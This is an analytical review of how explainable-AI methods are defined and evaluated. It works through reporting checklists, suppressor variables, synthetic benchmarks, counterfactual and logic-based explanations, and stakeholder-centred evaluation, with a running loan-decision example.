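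Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, avoid this problem by scoring plausibility and fidelity separately. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but their "explainability card" is a proposal, not a rule for manufacturers. One part of the card describes the method, its audience and task, its limitations and how its developers validated it. The other gives scores for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness.

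To illustrate the scores, Lago and colleagues compared two heatmap methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. Varying the radiation dose or rotating the image changed the heatmaps noticeably, even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable. One method's heatmaps overlapped the lesions much more than the other's. The case study did not include a usefulness score, so it does not show whether either method's heatmaps would help a radiologist.

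| | Five-point checklist | Fact Sheets | CLIX-M | Explainability card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One paper | One method | One clinical study | One explanation feature in a medical device |
| Size | 5 points | 36 items | 14 items | 4 descriptive parts and 4 scores |
| Audience | Part of the definition | Own item | No separate item | Part of "context of use" |
| Agreement with the model | Faithfulness | Soundness | No separate item | Fidelity |
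| Agreement with people's knowledge | No separate point | Coherence | Reasonableness | Plausibility |
| A result that would refute the claim | Own point | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item |
| Limits | No separate point | Caveats and assumptions | XAI limitations | Limitations and recommendations |

Only Moshkovitz and colleagues ask what would refute the claim, but they have no separate point for the claim's limits. None of the four tools has a separate item for the question the explanation answers. This is a serious gap in the loan example, because the attribution, the counterfactual and the sufficient reason all concern the same refusal and could all go to the same applicant. If a paper named only its target and audience, a reader still could not tell which of the three it meant.

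The audience also needs more than a one-word description. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) identify poorly described tasks, studies without context and too little testing with the intended users as the main problems in work on data analysis. They propose that researchers report users' expertise in the subject, in AI and in data analysis separately. A loan officer and a data scientist are both "experts", but they will read a list of feature scores very differently.

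### A model statement for the loan

Suppose a team develops a method that tells refused applicants what income would have been enough. The table shows how the team could report its notion of explanation, alongside a version too vague to help a reader.

| | Clear statement | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation target | One refusal by the lender's current scoring formula | AI lending decisions |
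| Audience | Refused applicants with no training in lending, AI or data analysis | Users and other stakeholders |
| Question answered | What is the smallest rise in income that would have led to approval, with savings and missed payments unchanged? | Why did the model decide this? |
| Purpose | To help applicants judge when to apply again | To increase transparency |
| Claim | The formula approves the applicant at the income we state and at no lower income. Applicants who see this figure predict the result of a new application better than applicants who see only the refusal. | Our explanations are faithful and build trust |
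| Test that could refute the claim | Run the formula at the stated income and just below it: one refusal at the stated income, or one approval below it, refutes the claim about the formula. Randomly assign applicants to see the figure or only the refusal: equally good predictions in both groups count against the claim about people. | Case studies illustrate the benefits |
| Limits | Covers only refusals that a higher income could reverse, and only while the formula stays the same. Makes no claim about whether the refusal was fair or lawful. | None given |

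The refused applicant in the loan example provides an easy test of the formula. The method should return an income of 4.5, which brings the score to exactly 4. At an income of 4.4, the score is 3.8 and the lender still refuses. If the method returned 5, the lender would approve the applicant at that income, but the claim would be false because a lower income is enough.

Writing down the limits also reveals a group the method can't help. An applicant with 4 missed payments scores at most 12 + 3 − 12 = 3, even with the highest possible income and savings, so no rise in income can reverse the refusal. A team that reported only its average success might never mention these applicants.

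The two claims need separate tests because either can be true without the other. The income figure could be correct and still confuse applicants, for example if they assumed the lender would also overlook a new missed payment.

The vague statement fails because it rules out almost nothing. All three answers to the refusal fit its question, so a reader can't tell which one the team produced. The team doesn't say how it would measure faithfulness or trust, and it can choose case studies that make the method look good.

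A team that used feature attribution could fill in the same form. Its question would be how much each feature contributes to the gap between this applicant and a reference applicant. Under "limits", it would have to give the reference applicant's values, since the attribution scores depend on them.

### Box-ticking and convenient notions

Critics can object that authors will fill in forms like this without changing how they do research. Some ways of measuring compliance would encourage that. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* scored studies against DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical tests of AI decision support, giving each item 1 if it was reported and 0 if it was missing. Under that scoring, a paper that gave its intended user as "users" would earn the same point as one that gave "refused applicants with no training in AI".

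Sokol and Flach defend checklists by comparing them with the ones surgical teams use to account for every tool after an operation, which prevent simple mistakes by experienced people. But a surgical team can check immediately whether a clamp is missing, while it is hard to show that a purpose such as "transparency", once written down, is wrong. Sokol and Flach also argue that a list like theirs could have prevented some of LIME's problems, such as its unstable explanations. However, they wrote their example sheet after other researchers had found those problems, so it doesn't show that the original designers would have noticed them.

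Some items on a reporting form are harder to fill in with empty answers than others. If an author names a result that would refute the claim, reviewers can check whether the author looked for it. A short form built around that item would probably do more good than a long one without it. Sokol and Flach instead chose to let people use as much or as little of their fact sheet as they want, and they avoided the word "standard" because they feared that enforcement would slow research and put people off. That makes the sheet easier to adopt, but it also lets authors leave out exactly the items on which their method does badly.

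The more serious objection is that researchers can pick whichever notion of explanation their method satisfies. Suppose a team tries to produce faithful attributions, but its method fails the faithfulness test. The team could then report that the method aims at plausibility, cite a survey in which users liked the heatmaps, and complete every row of the form honestly. Ehsan and Riedl's requirement to begin with stakeholders' needs makes this harder, but the team could still choose stakeholders whose needs the method already meets.

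Defenders of pluralism can rightly reply that a clearly stated notion at least limits what the team may claim. A reader who sees "users liked it" under the claim knows not to use the method to audit a model. But the reader still can't tell whether the team tried something else first and failed. To show that it didn't choose its notion to fit the results, the team has to write and date the statement before it runs the tests, as medical researchers do when they register a trial's main outcome in advance. Sokol and Flach recommend using their template as a "work sheet" during development, but they also allow people to complete it afterwards.

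## Stating a formal problem for each use

A team can date its statement, name its audience and test its claims without saying what would make an explanation correct. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider this the field's main fault. They want researchers to state mathematically what an explanation has to tell its reader, and only then design a method. They expect many formal problems, each with its own criterion of correctness, because a regulator, a doctor and a developer need different information. They therefore don't ask for a single definition of explanation.

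They propose six steps: find out what stakeholders need to know, turn that need into a formal problem, design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and only then improve secondary qualities such as robustness. They say that some existing frameworks, including Sokol and Flach's fact sheets, are still too abstract to give concrete rules for a particular use.

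### The charge of circularity

Haufe and colleagues argue that popular methods are circular, meaning that each one defines the problem it solves. Their main example is LIME. Suppose LIME gives sneezing the largest weight in a prediction of flu, and a doctor asks whether sneezing was the most important symptom. Ribeiro and colleagues did not define the correct features independently of the algorithm, so the only answer is that "important" means "has a large weight in LIME's fit". LIME can't be wrong by that definition, so its output can't confirm anything.

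The charge is a little too strong, because LIME does state an objective, a close local fit with few terms. It can fail at that, for example by sampling too few altered copies. But that objective isn't linked to the doctor's question, since a good local fit doesn't guarantee that a heavily weighted symptom has anything to do with flu. SHAP's uniqueness proof doesn't supply the link either. Haufe and colleagues accept axioms like the ones behind that proof as sanity checks, but such axioms don't settle whether an explanation is correct for a given purpose.

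### The statistical association property

Their own candidate criterion is the statistical association property. A feature attribution method has this property if every feature it gives importance to is statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model learned to predict. Two variables are associated if knowing one changes the probabilities of the other. The property is only a minimum requirement, since a method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it.

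Many methods fail even this, and Haufe and colleagues show why with a small classification problem that they call Example A. The class Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model sees two features:

X1 = Z + H1

X2 = H2

H1 and H2 are normally distributed noise with mean zero, variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8. X1 contains the class plus noise. X2 contains only noise and is independent of the class, so a model given only X2 would be right half the time. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a realistic version, in which a model detects epilepsy from one brain region and also uses a noise probe in an unaffected region.

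X2 is useful because its noise is correlated with the noise in X1. The covariance of H1 and H2 is 0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5 = 0.506. Dividing by the variance of H2 gives 0.506 / 0.5 = 1.012, so the best estimate of the noise in X1 is 1.012 × X2. The best linear model subtracts this estimate from X1 and predicts +1 when the result, X1 − 1.012 × X2, is positive. The weights are 0.70 for X1 and −0.71 for X2 when rescaled so that their squares add up to 1.

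The gain in accuracy depends on how much noise remains. The class moves the score 1 above or below the threshold of zero, and the model errs when the remaining noise pushes the score to the other side.

| | X1 alone | X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the remaining noise | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288 |
| Standard deviation | 0.894 | 0.537 |
| Shift of 1, in standard deviations | 1.118 | 1.863 |
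| Accuracy (from the normal distribution) | 86.8% | 96.9% |

Using X2 raises accuracy from about 87% to about 97%, and the model weights X2 slightly more than the only feature that carries information about the class.

X2 is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. In photographs, parts of the background that capture the lighting can also be suppressor variables.

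### Which methods give the suppressor importance

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives mathematically how common methods behave on this model. The input X1 = −0.2, X2 = −1.0 illustrates the results. X1 alone points to class −1, but X2 indicates that the noise is strongly negative, so the model corrects for it. The score is 0.70 × (−0.2) + 0.71 × 1.0 = 0.57, so the model predicts +1.

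| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, which LIME roughly reproduces here | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, filling in absent features without regard to correlation | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| SHAP, filling in absent features given the ones present | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Nearest counterfactual (change needed) | −0.40 | +0.41 |
| Rise in squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Pattern (covariance of the feature with the model's output) | 0.91 | 0 |

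Of the methods in the table, only Pattern, from earlier work by Haufe and others, gives the suppressor a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues found a few others that do, including one that plots the model's average output against each feature in the real data. All of these methods use the correlations in the training data, but the third row of the table shows that using them is not enough. Permutation importance, partial dependence plots and integrated gradients, which are also widely used, all give the suppressor a nonzero score.

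The usual automatic check doesn't detect this problem. Many faithfulness tests remove a feature and look for a drop in performance. Removing X2 lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, so an explanation that highlights X2 passes. Using a simpler model doesn't avoid the problem either. A linear model with two terms is about as readable as a model can be, but its weights would mislead a reader who took them as a guide to the class.

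### Consequences for debugging, discovery and interventions

An explanation used for debugging can raise a false alarm. If a heatmap of a mammogram highlights tissue unrelated to cancer, a radiologist may reject the model as faulty when it is only using that tissue to correct for the brightness of the image. Similarly, if an explanation assigns importance to a protected attribute such as sex, that does not show that a hiring model favours one group, because the model may be using the attribute to remove variation related to sex from another feature.

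In scientific discovery, researchers use importance scores to pick candidates for experiments. A biologist who followed the SHAP scores in the table would start with X2, which can't lead to a finding about the class. Haufe and colleagues also warn that people may adapt their beliefs to a suppressor that explanations repeatedly highlight.

Interventions carry the most direct risk. The counterfactual in the table involves changing X2, which would help reverse the model's prediction but would not change the actual class. Informative features can mislead too. If a genetic condition causes a symptom, treating the symptom may change the model's output without affecting the condition. Haufe and colleagues conclude that recommendations from counterfactuals apply only to the model's output, and that applying them to the real target would be irresponsible.

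### Benchmarks with known answers

In real data, nobody knows which features should count as important, so researchers build synthetic data in which they choose the important features themselves. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an early benchmark with linear data, found that many popular methods performed poorly. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the approach to problems that a linear model can't solve.

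Each XAI-TRIS dataset has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. An image contains a T-shaped or L-shaped block, or both, on a noisy background, and a model has to work out the class from the shapes. There are four tasks:

- in the linear task, the T appears near the top left for one class and the L near the bottom right for the other;
- in the multiplicative task, the positions are the same but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it;
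- in the rigid task, the shape moves and turns at random;
- in the XOR task, both shapes appear, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both brighter or both darker than the background) or opposite signs.

The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels just outside a shape carry information about the noise inside it and become suppressors. Clark and colleagues trained three types of model, required at least 80% accuracy, and tested sixteen explanation methods. One of their scores is the share of total importance assigned to the shapes' pixels. They also scored four baselines that don't use the model, including two filters that mark edges.

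In most cases the methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, as the theory predicts. On the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, one of the edge filters beat nearly every explanation method, even though the models there were at least 99.5% accurate. No method was best overall. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the rigid task because its shapes stand out unusually clearly.

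The edge filter's success is a problem for the benchmark as well as for the explanation methods. The filter can't explain a model it has no access to, so a high score shows only that a method finds the shape.

The XOR task also exposes a gap in the statistical association property. Each shape is equally often bright and dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Read literally, the property would require zero importance everywhere. Clark and colleagues count the shapes' pixels as important anyway, because they are related to the class by construction. This is sensible, but the property then needs a version for combinations of features, which a scientist looking for interacting genes would want to find.

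Gjølbye and colleagues report newer results for PatternLocal, a method that starts from a local linear fit such as LIME's and then measures how each feature varies with that fit in similar training examples. On XAI-TRIS, it clearly beat the other methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, except that edge filters matched or outperformed it on the rigid task with smoothed noise. On brain scans with artificial lesions, PatternLocal's average distance from the correct map was 0.166 and LIME's was 0.171 (lower is better). That gap is small given standard deviations of about 0.03, and both did worse than the other explanation methods. About 3% of the importance PatternLocal assigned fell on the lesions. They suspect that many small scores elsewhere inflated the error, but the result doesn't fit their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. They also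 tuned each method's settings against the known answers, which nobody can do with real data.

Other benchmarks take their known answers from the model instead of the data. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) separate the features responsible for the true label from those that influence the prediction, and test explanations against the features that influence the prediction. They remove one part of a synthetic input, such as the wings of a drawn bird, and take the change in the model's output as that part's true importance. They found significant limitations in nine widely used methods. A suppressor would count as important under this benchmark, which is correct if the question is what influences the output. The benchmark also brings back a form of circularity, because many methods estimate importance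 by removing parts of the input, and a method that removed the same parts in the same way would score perfectly by definition.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which tests heatmap methods for images, tries to avoid the choice. Its models classify shapes on busy backgrounds with about 99% accuracy, so the paper assumes that they rely on the shapes and not on the background. Example A is a reason for caution, because its more accurate model uses the irrelevant feature.

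### Counterfactual search with constraints

The statistical association property tests whether a method can serve certain purposes, but some researchers start by stating a complete problem. One such problem is to find the easiest feasible change that reverses a decision. For the refused applicant in the loan example, who can't undo a missed payment, the solution is to raise income from 3 to 4.5 if savings stay the same.

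An exact solution guarantees that the change reverses the model's decision and that no smaller permitted change does, under the chosen measure of size. Finding it takes one line of arithmetic for the lender's formula, but a deep network requires a search. If the search stops at the first change that reverses the decision, that change may not be the smallest.

In practice, changing one feature can also change others. Suppose each extra unit of income lets the applicant save one more unit. Raising income from 3 to 4 then raises savings from 1 to 2, and the new score is 8 + 2 − 6 = 4, which is enough. The applicant therefore didn't need to raise income by 1.5, as advised. Haufe and colleagues describe work by Karimi and others that accounts for such effects by searching over actions in a causal model, which specifies how each feature affects the others. Karimi and others proved that such advice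 generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, which observational data can't supply, and then developed methods that need only partial knowledge. The main obstacle may therefore be a lack of causal knowledge rather than of computing time.

Even with a perfect causal model of the inputs, the guarantee covers only the lender's decision. An applicant who follows the advice will get the loan but may be no more likely to repay it.

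### Sufficient reasons with proofs

Logic-based methods find sufficient reasons and prove that those reasons guarantee the output. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) contrasts them with popular methods that offer no guarantee, and cites an explanation for a loan decision that was consistent with both refusal and approval. "You had 2 missed payments" has the same fault in the loan example, because an applicant with 2 missed payments, an income of 6 and savings of 3 scores 12 + 3 − 6 = 9 and gets the loan.

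A researcher can find a sufficient reason by starting with all the applicant's values fixed and releasing them one at a time. After each release, the researcher checks whether any values of the released features could lead to approval.

1. Release savings. The best possible score is 6 + 3 − 6 = 3, so the lender still refuses, and savings can stay free.
2. Release income as well. The score can now reach 9, so income has to stay fixed.
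3. Release missed payments instead. With none, the score can reach 6 + 3 = 9, so they have to stay fixed too.

Income and missed payments together are the reason, and step 1 proves it. The checks were easy because the formula is monotonic, meaning that raising one feature always moves the score in the same direction, so only the extreme values matter. Marques-Silva reports that one explanation is also quick to compute for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. For other models, the number of cases can grow exponentially (30 free yes/no features have more than a billion combinations), so researchers use an automated solver for each check. He argues that solvers can usually complete these checks in practice, and cites random forests, for which exact explanations took less time than approximate ones. He also acknowledges that the first experiments raised doubts about whether the method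 was practical. Success with random forests does not show that the method will work for a large neural network.

The guarantee can also make explanations long, because it covers every combination of the other inputs, including ones that never occur. Marques-Silva describes shortening them by excluding impossible inputs, or by accepting a high probability instead of certainty, which gives up part of the proof.

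A method can solve its formal problem and still not give a particular reader the information they need. In Example A, the only sufficient reason for the prediction contains both features, because extreme values of either one could reverse the prediction. The proof is valid, but a scientist can't learn from it that only X1 is related to the class.

### Truth to the model or truth to the data

The main objection to Haufe and colleagues is that the model does use the suppressor, so an explanation true to the model should show it. This matters in practice if the correlation between the two noise terms disappears after deployment, perhaps because someone replaces a sensor. Subtracting 1.012 × X2 then adds noise instead of removing it, which raises the noise variance to 0.8 + 1.024 × 0.5 = 1.312. Accuracy falls to about 81%, worse than the 87% from X1 alone. An engineer whose explanation gave X2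 zero importance would have had no warning of this drop.

Haufe and colleagues partly concede the point. One need they list is a developer's need to know every feature the model uses, so as to drop the rest. A developer who relied on Pattern for this would drop X2 and lose ten points of accuracy. The statistical association property is therefore the wrong criterion for this purpose, although Haufe and colleagues describe it as necessary for all the purposes they discuss, including diagnosing models.

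An earlier, related dispute was over which of two ways SHAP should fill in absent features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares them. Interventional values are calculated without accounting for correlations between features. A feature the model doesn't use always scores zero, but the calculation runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. Observational values account for the correlations, but can give importance to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from health-survey data, leaving out body mass index. Observational values still gave body mass index importance because it correlates with features the model uses. They note that this can help an auditor find a model that depends indirectly on an excluded attribute.

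"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values should depend on the application, and gives an example for each side. For loans, it trains a model to predict default, ranks each applicant's features by each kind of value, and sets the features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But in a linear model, a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in score from setting it to its average, so the test measured what the interventional ranking was built to predict. The result therefore supports the paper's view less than it seems to.

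In the second example, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. For a sparse model, which tends to choose one gene from a correlated group, observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. But interventional values did about as well when the model spread its weights over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while computing the observational values took six hours. A scientist who wants an explanation that is true to the data may therefore do better to change the model than to change the explanation method.

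*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third position, that credit should depend on which feature causes which. It shows that when two features are correlated only because of a common cause, its values match those that ignore the correlation, but other causal structures give different results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two kinds of value controversial, and calculates both on US census data.

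Observational SHAP values are "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense, but they do not satisfy Haufe and colleagues, since they gave X2 a score of 0.37 in Example A. Gjølbye and colleagues also want to stay true to the model. PatternLocal therefore relates features to the output of the local fit, because relating them to the true label would explain the task instead. The labels "true to the model" and "true to the data" thus cover several different questions. A developer can ask which inputs change the output, an auditor which features vary with the output, and a scientist which features are associated with the class. For Example A, the most useful report would answer the developer's and scientist's questions separately, stating that the model gives X2 a weight of −0.71 and that X2 has no association with the class.

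### Purposes that resist formal statement

Haufe and colleagues admit that nobody can formally prove that a formal problem captures what a stakeholder meant. They recommend that teams from several disciplines and professions seek consensus on the problem. In *Statistics and explainability*, Ghidini (2024) proposes defining an explanation as a statistical quantity, such as the expected change in a model's output when one variable changes, so that researchers can estimate it, attach a confidence interval and measure the error. Her proposal has the same limit that Haufe and colleagues describe. She claims that defining explanations this way removes the need for human studies, but accepts that a good explanation may also have to be useful, which people may need to judge. She lists defining a purpose for explanations among the problems that statistics leaves open.

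Some purposes, such as "increase trust", are too vague to formalise until someone decides when trust is deserved. Others are hard to formalise because they contain a value judgement. Haufe and colleagues mention a regulator who wants to know whether sex "unduly" affects hiring decisions. Suppose sex acts as a suppressor in a hiring model, as X2 does in Example A. The model uses sex to remove a distortion from a test score, so that its output is unrelated to sex. It breaks a rule against using sex but satisfies a rule that results must not vary with sex. Without sex as an input, the model would satisfy the first rule but break the second, because the distortion would remain in the test score. Either rule is easy to formalise, but the regulator cannot use a proof or benchmark to determine which one "unduly" means.

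## Starting from what a stakeholder has to do

A researcher can ask the regulator what decision depends on the meaning of "unduly", which a proof can't settle. Some researchers want all work on explanation to start from such decisions. They judge an explanation by what it lets a particular person do.

Differences between stakeholders may also account for much of the dispute over definitions. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) argues that the field lacks consensus because several distinct communities want explanations and have compatible but not identical concerns.

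### Three levels of evaluation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim gave this approach its best-known form in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which sorts evaluations into three levels by how close each comes to real use.

- Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on real tasks with the experts who do them. For example, loan officers could review real applications with and without explanations.
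- Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks and lay people. Volunteers could read an explanation and then predict whether the lender's formula approves an invented applicant.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses a proxy score and no people. Researchers could count the features in each explanation.

Tests with experts are the most expensive and the most direct. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxy scores were most appropriate when tests with people had already validated the same kind of model, or when such tests would be premature or unethical.

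*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews that still divide measures into human-grounded and functionally grounded ones. It also reviews 100 articles and sorts the measures in user studies into six dimensions. Researchers who decide to test with people therefore still have to choose what to measure, because a volunteer can like an explanation and work faster with it but make worse decisions.

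### From information to a satisfied need

The three levels describe where to test an explanation, but not how it is supposed to help. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model of how explanations are supposed to help. The loan example shows how the model works.

1. A method produces explanatory information. A counterfactual search, for instance, returns "an income of 4.5 would have been enough".
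2. The information changes the stakeholder's understanding. The applicant now expects a refusal at an income of 4 and an approval at 4.5.
3. The new understanding helps to satisfy one of the stakeholder's needs, which here is to decide when to apply again.
4. If the need remains unsatisfied, it prompts a further round of explanation.

Context affects the second and third steps. A person under time pressure may understand less from the same information, and a high-stakes decision may require a deeper understanding.

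Separating the steps helps researchers see why an explanation failed. If applicants can't say what would happen at an income of 4, the wording is probably at fault. If they predict the formula's result correctly but still can't plan, perhaps because they have no way to earn more, they need different information. Langer and colleagues list ways to measure understanding, such as asking people to draw how a system works, to predict its outputs or to say what extra information would make it more accurate.

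They also distinguish two ways of satisfying a need. A stakeholder's need for a fair system is satisfied substantially if the system is fair, and epistemically if the stakeholder can tell whether it is. Explanations contribute mainly to the epistemic side, because an explanation can expose an unfair rule but somebody still has to change it.

An explanation that shows people where a system fails can help them judge how far to trust it, and they may rightly trust it less. A study that counts higher trust as success would record that explanation as a failure.

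Langer and colleagues compiled their list of 29 needs from more than 100 publications and assigned the needs to five classes of stakeholder: users, developers, affected parties, deployers (who decide where to introduce a system) and regulators. When a publication didn't say who had a need, they assigned it themselves, mostly by common sense. The list therefore records what researchers believe stakeholders want, and most of the publications claim that explanations help without testing it. For trust, 67 of the 78 publications cited did not test the claim. Of the 11 that did, two found supporting evidence, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

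Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, reach a similar position by conceptual argument alone. They judge an explanation by what someone will use it for (its functional role), what its audience knows, and what information the system can supply. In one of their examples, a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage.

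Langer and colleagues give little attention in their model to what information a system can supply, but a system may be unable to supply the explanation that everyone wants. A developer can print the rules in a decision tree, but a deep network contains equations and may have no rule that corresponds to the reason a doctor is asking for.

Gilpin and colleagues also warn against asking people whether an explanation satisfies them. They cite a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and others, which found that people accept empty information if it has the form of an explanation. A system can therefore gain trust without deserving it. This warning fits poorly with their own table of ideal properties, which lists high faithfulness for explanations given to developers and regulators, but only low faithfulness for those meant to give confidence to people affected by a decision. Affected people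 need faithful explanations too, since a refused applicant may plan a year around an income figure in one.

### What professionals said they wanted

In *Explainable AI: roles and stakeholders, desirements and challenges* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, many of them military or intelligence systems. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average. The researchers used the answers to compile a Stakeholder Playbook, which lists what people in each role want explained, whom or what they need access to, and what designers should be careful about.

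The entries are more concrete than "transparency" or "trust". People who buy systems want to know what data trained the model and whether it resembles the data the model will process in use. Trainers want a large collection of edge cases, situations in which a system is close to failing. Developers want to change inputs and watch the outputs.

Several findings contradict common assumptions in the field. Only about half of the interviewees said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Many preferred to explore a system themselves or question an engineer they trusted, and they asked about the data more often than about the model's inner workings. Some needed to understand the system well enough to explain it to someone else, such as a client or commander.

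Hoffman and colleagues also found that people in different roles often wanted the same explanation. This counts against Gilpin and colleagues' claim that an explanation suited to one role is useless for others. All but two of the interviewees had worked in more than one role, so a job title was a poor guide to what someone wanted to know.

The sample limits how far the Playbook applies. All 18 interviewees had postgraduate degrees, and the Playbook has no entry for people affected by a decision, so it does not directly help a refused applicant. The interviewees' frequent remarks about trust are weak evidence, because the interview instructions had mentioned trust.

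### From needs to operational definitions

A team cannot yet test a requirement like "needs to understand the data". Software engineers handle other broad demands through requirements analysis, which turns what people want into conditions that a system must meet. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, treat explainability as a non-functional requirement, a quality of the whole system, like security. *A Systematic Method to Understand Requirements for Explainable AI (XAI) Systems* (2019) describes a five-step method, developed in an industrial case, for identifying what explanations people need and assessing whether existing techniques can supply them.

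*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, by Raymond Sheh and Isaac Monteath, offers categories for matching requirements to techniques. An analyst specifies three properties. Sheh and Monteath derived the categories from earlier classifications and worked examples, not interviews.

- Source is where the information comes from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision, while a post-hoc rationalisation comes from observing that process from outside.
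- Depth is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers how the model used its inputs, and a model explanation also covers how training produced the model.
- Scope is what the explanation is meant to cover. A justification concerns particular decisions, while a teaching explanation helps someone understand the system more generally.

Sheh and Monteath also separate attribute explanations that only identify the important inputs from those that show how the model used them. In the loan example, "missed payments mattered most" only identifies an input, while "the lender would have approved you at an income of 4.5" shows how the formula used one, because it gives the income at which the decision changes. A developer who wants to know why training gave missed payments a weight of −3 needs a model explanation instead.

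Under these categories, accident investigations and legal compliance call for introspective explanations that go back to training, while a service robot that surprises its user can give a less extensive explanation. The categories help a team rule out unsuitable techniques early, but they describe only the kind of information needed. A team could supply that information and still not know whether it helped anyone do better work.

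In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) call an explanation actionable if it supports practical action. In interviews, they asked nine doctors and five computer-science teachers what they would do with an explanation. They asked about actions because people without technical training often can't specify an algorithm. A doctor may not ask for "model variables", but she can say that she wants to check whether a recommendation took drug interactions into account.

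Interviews lasted 72 minutes on average. In the scenarios, doctors had to choose a drug dose for a patient whom other doctors were also treating, and teachers had to place students in courses. Participants thought aloud while looking at a static picture of an interface. Two researchers then coded 737 quotes for what information participants wanted and what they would do with it. The second coder checked 160 of the quotes and agreed well with the first (a kappa of 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

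The resulting catalogue links 12 categories of information to 60 actions. The categories fall under four themes.

| Theme | Categories of information |
|---|---|
| Model exposure | The variables behind an output; outcomes under other inputs |
| Model creation | Technical specification; the creators' assumptions; the data and their sources |
| User environment | Trusted outside references; qualifications of creators and users; other users' experiences; relationships with other users |
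| User accountability | Ways to get help or give feedback; consequences for the user; consequences for others, such as patients |

Participants mentioned outside references most often. Doctors wanted to compare a recommendation with research papers and practice guidelines, and teachers wanted state standards. Most XAI methods produce information only about the model, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would leave out what these participants asked for most. Participants also didn't distinguish the model from the explanation or the interface, so a designer who hears "the system doesn't fit my work" could spend months improving the wrong part.

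An accuracy figure can be useless to people if it doesn't help them decide what to do. One teacher, for example, didn't know what counted as good accuracy, but she asked what would happen to the 5% of students the system got wrong and whether they would know how to correct it.

Of the 60 actions, 13 were interactions with the system, 17 took place outside it (such as consulting a colleague) and 30 were mental, such as recognising options or comparing an output with other knowledge. Mental actions were also the most frequent, with 2,190 instances against 270 external actions and 200 interactions with the system. Mansi and colleagues conclude that evaluations have neglected mental actions. That may well be true, but the counts exaggerate how common these actions are. The 2,660 instances came from 737 quotes, so single remarks must often have counted several times. Participants were also thinking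 aloud in front of a picture that didn't respond, so they had little opportunity for other kinds of action.

Mansi and colleagues suggest using the catalogue to state in advance which information should lead to which action, and then checking whether it does. In their example, the designers of a tool for child-welfare workers expect a risk score to change which cases the workers investigate. If workers instead discuss the score with a colleague, the designers learn that the tool needs to support discussion.

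The catalogue doesn't include a way to judge whether an action is a good one. One doctor said they would trust the application more if they could see the model's variables, and trusting it more counts as a mental action. But a false list of variables could have the same effect. An operational definition therefore has to include a measure of success as well as an action.

### A developer, a loan officer and a refused applicant

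Hoffman and colleagues describe an IBM demonstration that gives a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer different explanations of a loan decision. Researchers can use the same three roles to derive operational definitions of explanation for the lender's formula, which approves applicants when 2 × income + savings − 3 × missed payments is at least 4.

| | Developer | Loan officer | Refused applicant |
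|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the software apply the formula as written? | Which entries do I have to verify before I uphold this refusal? | What income would be enough if nothing else changed? |
| Action | Find and repair faults | Verify those entries, then uphold or correct the refusal | Choose when to apply again |
| Useful information | Feature attribution, with the reference applicant stated | Sufficient reason | Counterfactual |
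| Success measure | Share of planted faults found in an hour, and number of false alarms | Share of wrong refusals corrected and of right refusals upheld | Share who are approved on applying again, and how long they waited after they first qualified |

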